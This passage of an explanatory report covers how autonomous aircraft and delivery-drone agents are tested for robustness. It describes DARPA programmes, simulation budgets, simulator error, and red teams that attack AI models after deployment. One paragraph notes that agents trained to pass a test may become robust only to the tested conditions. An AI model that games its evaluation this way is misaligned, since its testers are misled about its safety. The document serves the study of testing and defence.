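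The team tested the modified aircraft before letting an agent fly it. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) describes simulation dating back to 2024, months of ground tests, and piloted flights in June 2026 to check that the modified aircraft worked. An agent first took control in July, so any fault in June must have come from something other than the agent's decisions.

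These plans describe what the agents will face but do not set pass marks. DARPA's *AI Reinforcements (AIR)*, a summary of the original call for proposals, sets out two phases over four years and calls for a "robust" combat capability, but it does not define "robust" numerically either. Its requirement for models that capture uncertainty could still help testers, who could next fly in the conditions where a model's predictions are uncertain.

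Each stage in moving from one opponent to four adds communication between aircraft, shared targeting and more complicated safety rules, so a fall in performance could have several causes. To measure brittleness, DARPA could hold the number of aircraft constant and vary one condition at a time. For example, it could run the same engagement with one, two, four and eight false radar tracks, and record defeats, safety violations and losses of control separately.

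### Objections to the programme

The obvious objection is the cost and time required. DARPA estimates that flight testing accounts for up to a quarter of an aircraft's development cost and more than half of its development time. Search estimates that the ACE dogfighting programme took tens of millions of dollars and several years, although one team trained a new type of agent and flew it within six months.

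For a small drone, most of the testing is done in simulation. Suppose the company runs 100 flights at each of eight severities for six conditions, another 100 for each of the 15 pairs of conditions, 50,000 for the search, and 1,100 for the acceptance rule. At 30 seconds of computing time each, these 57,400 flights would take 100 processors less than five hours, although training the adversary would take longer. The real flights would cost far more, but the company can use the simulations to decide which ones are worth making. EASA argues that the amount of evidence should depend on the risk, so a light drone over farmland should need less than a heavy one over a city.

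DARPA hopes to cut the cost of test flights through its CyPhER Forge programme, in which an AI test agent will choose each manoeuvre for the information it is likely to provide. The aim is to need a tenth as many test points as a conventional plan. The agent must also recognise unsafe manoeuvres. DARPA's limit for missed safety alarms is 10% during early development and 1% in the phase that includes live flights. The programme is only beginning and these are targets, so developers cannot yet count on the savings.

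Developers will probably train agents to pass the test, and some of this is useful. If the rule requires a transition point of 15 m/s, an agent trained to meet it will be safer in strong wind. But the agent may become robust only to the conditions in the test. Testing under conditions withheld from developers reduces this risk, but an agent can still enter service with a failure that neither the developers nor the evaluator thought of.

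Simulator error is harder to deal with. If the simulator understates the force of the wind by 15%, agent B's simulated transition point of 16.0 m/s would correspond to about 14.8 m/s in reality, because force grows roughly with the square of wind speed. The agent would then fail the rule. The narrow interval of 15.9 to 16.1 m/s does not account for this error, because it reflects only the number of simulated flights. Hardware replays and matched test flights can reveal the error if they include strong enough winds. But testers avoid flying real drones where they expect crashes, so the simulator is least reliable near the transition point. The company can fly a few expendable drones past the declared limit, or widen the required margin to allow for the likely error.

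Opponents who adapt after deployment are the most serious problem for this kind of programme. The acceptance rule covers one adversary with a fixed budget and limited training, but a real opponent can study the agent for months and use methods outside that budget. In the Go experiments, new opponents kept finding ways past defences that had stopped earlier opponents.

The agent's own side can partly address this problem by continuing to attack the agent. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* aims to create red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, for operational tests of AI-enabled ground vehicles and helicopters. The teams may use physical objects, attacks on the AI model, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. A red team that keeps working after deployment can find some weaknesses before an enemy does, and the effort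 needed to find each one shows whether the agent is becoming harder to defeat.

For a delivery drone, the most likely adversary is probably someone interfering with satellite navigation. The company can give its approval an expiry date, repeat the attack tests with new methods, and withdraw the approval early if anyone demonstrates an attack that the original budget did not cover.
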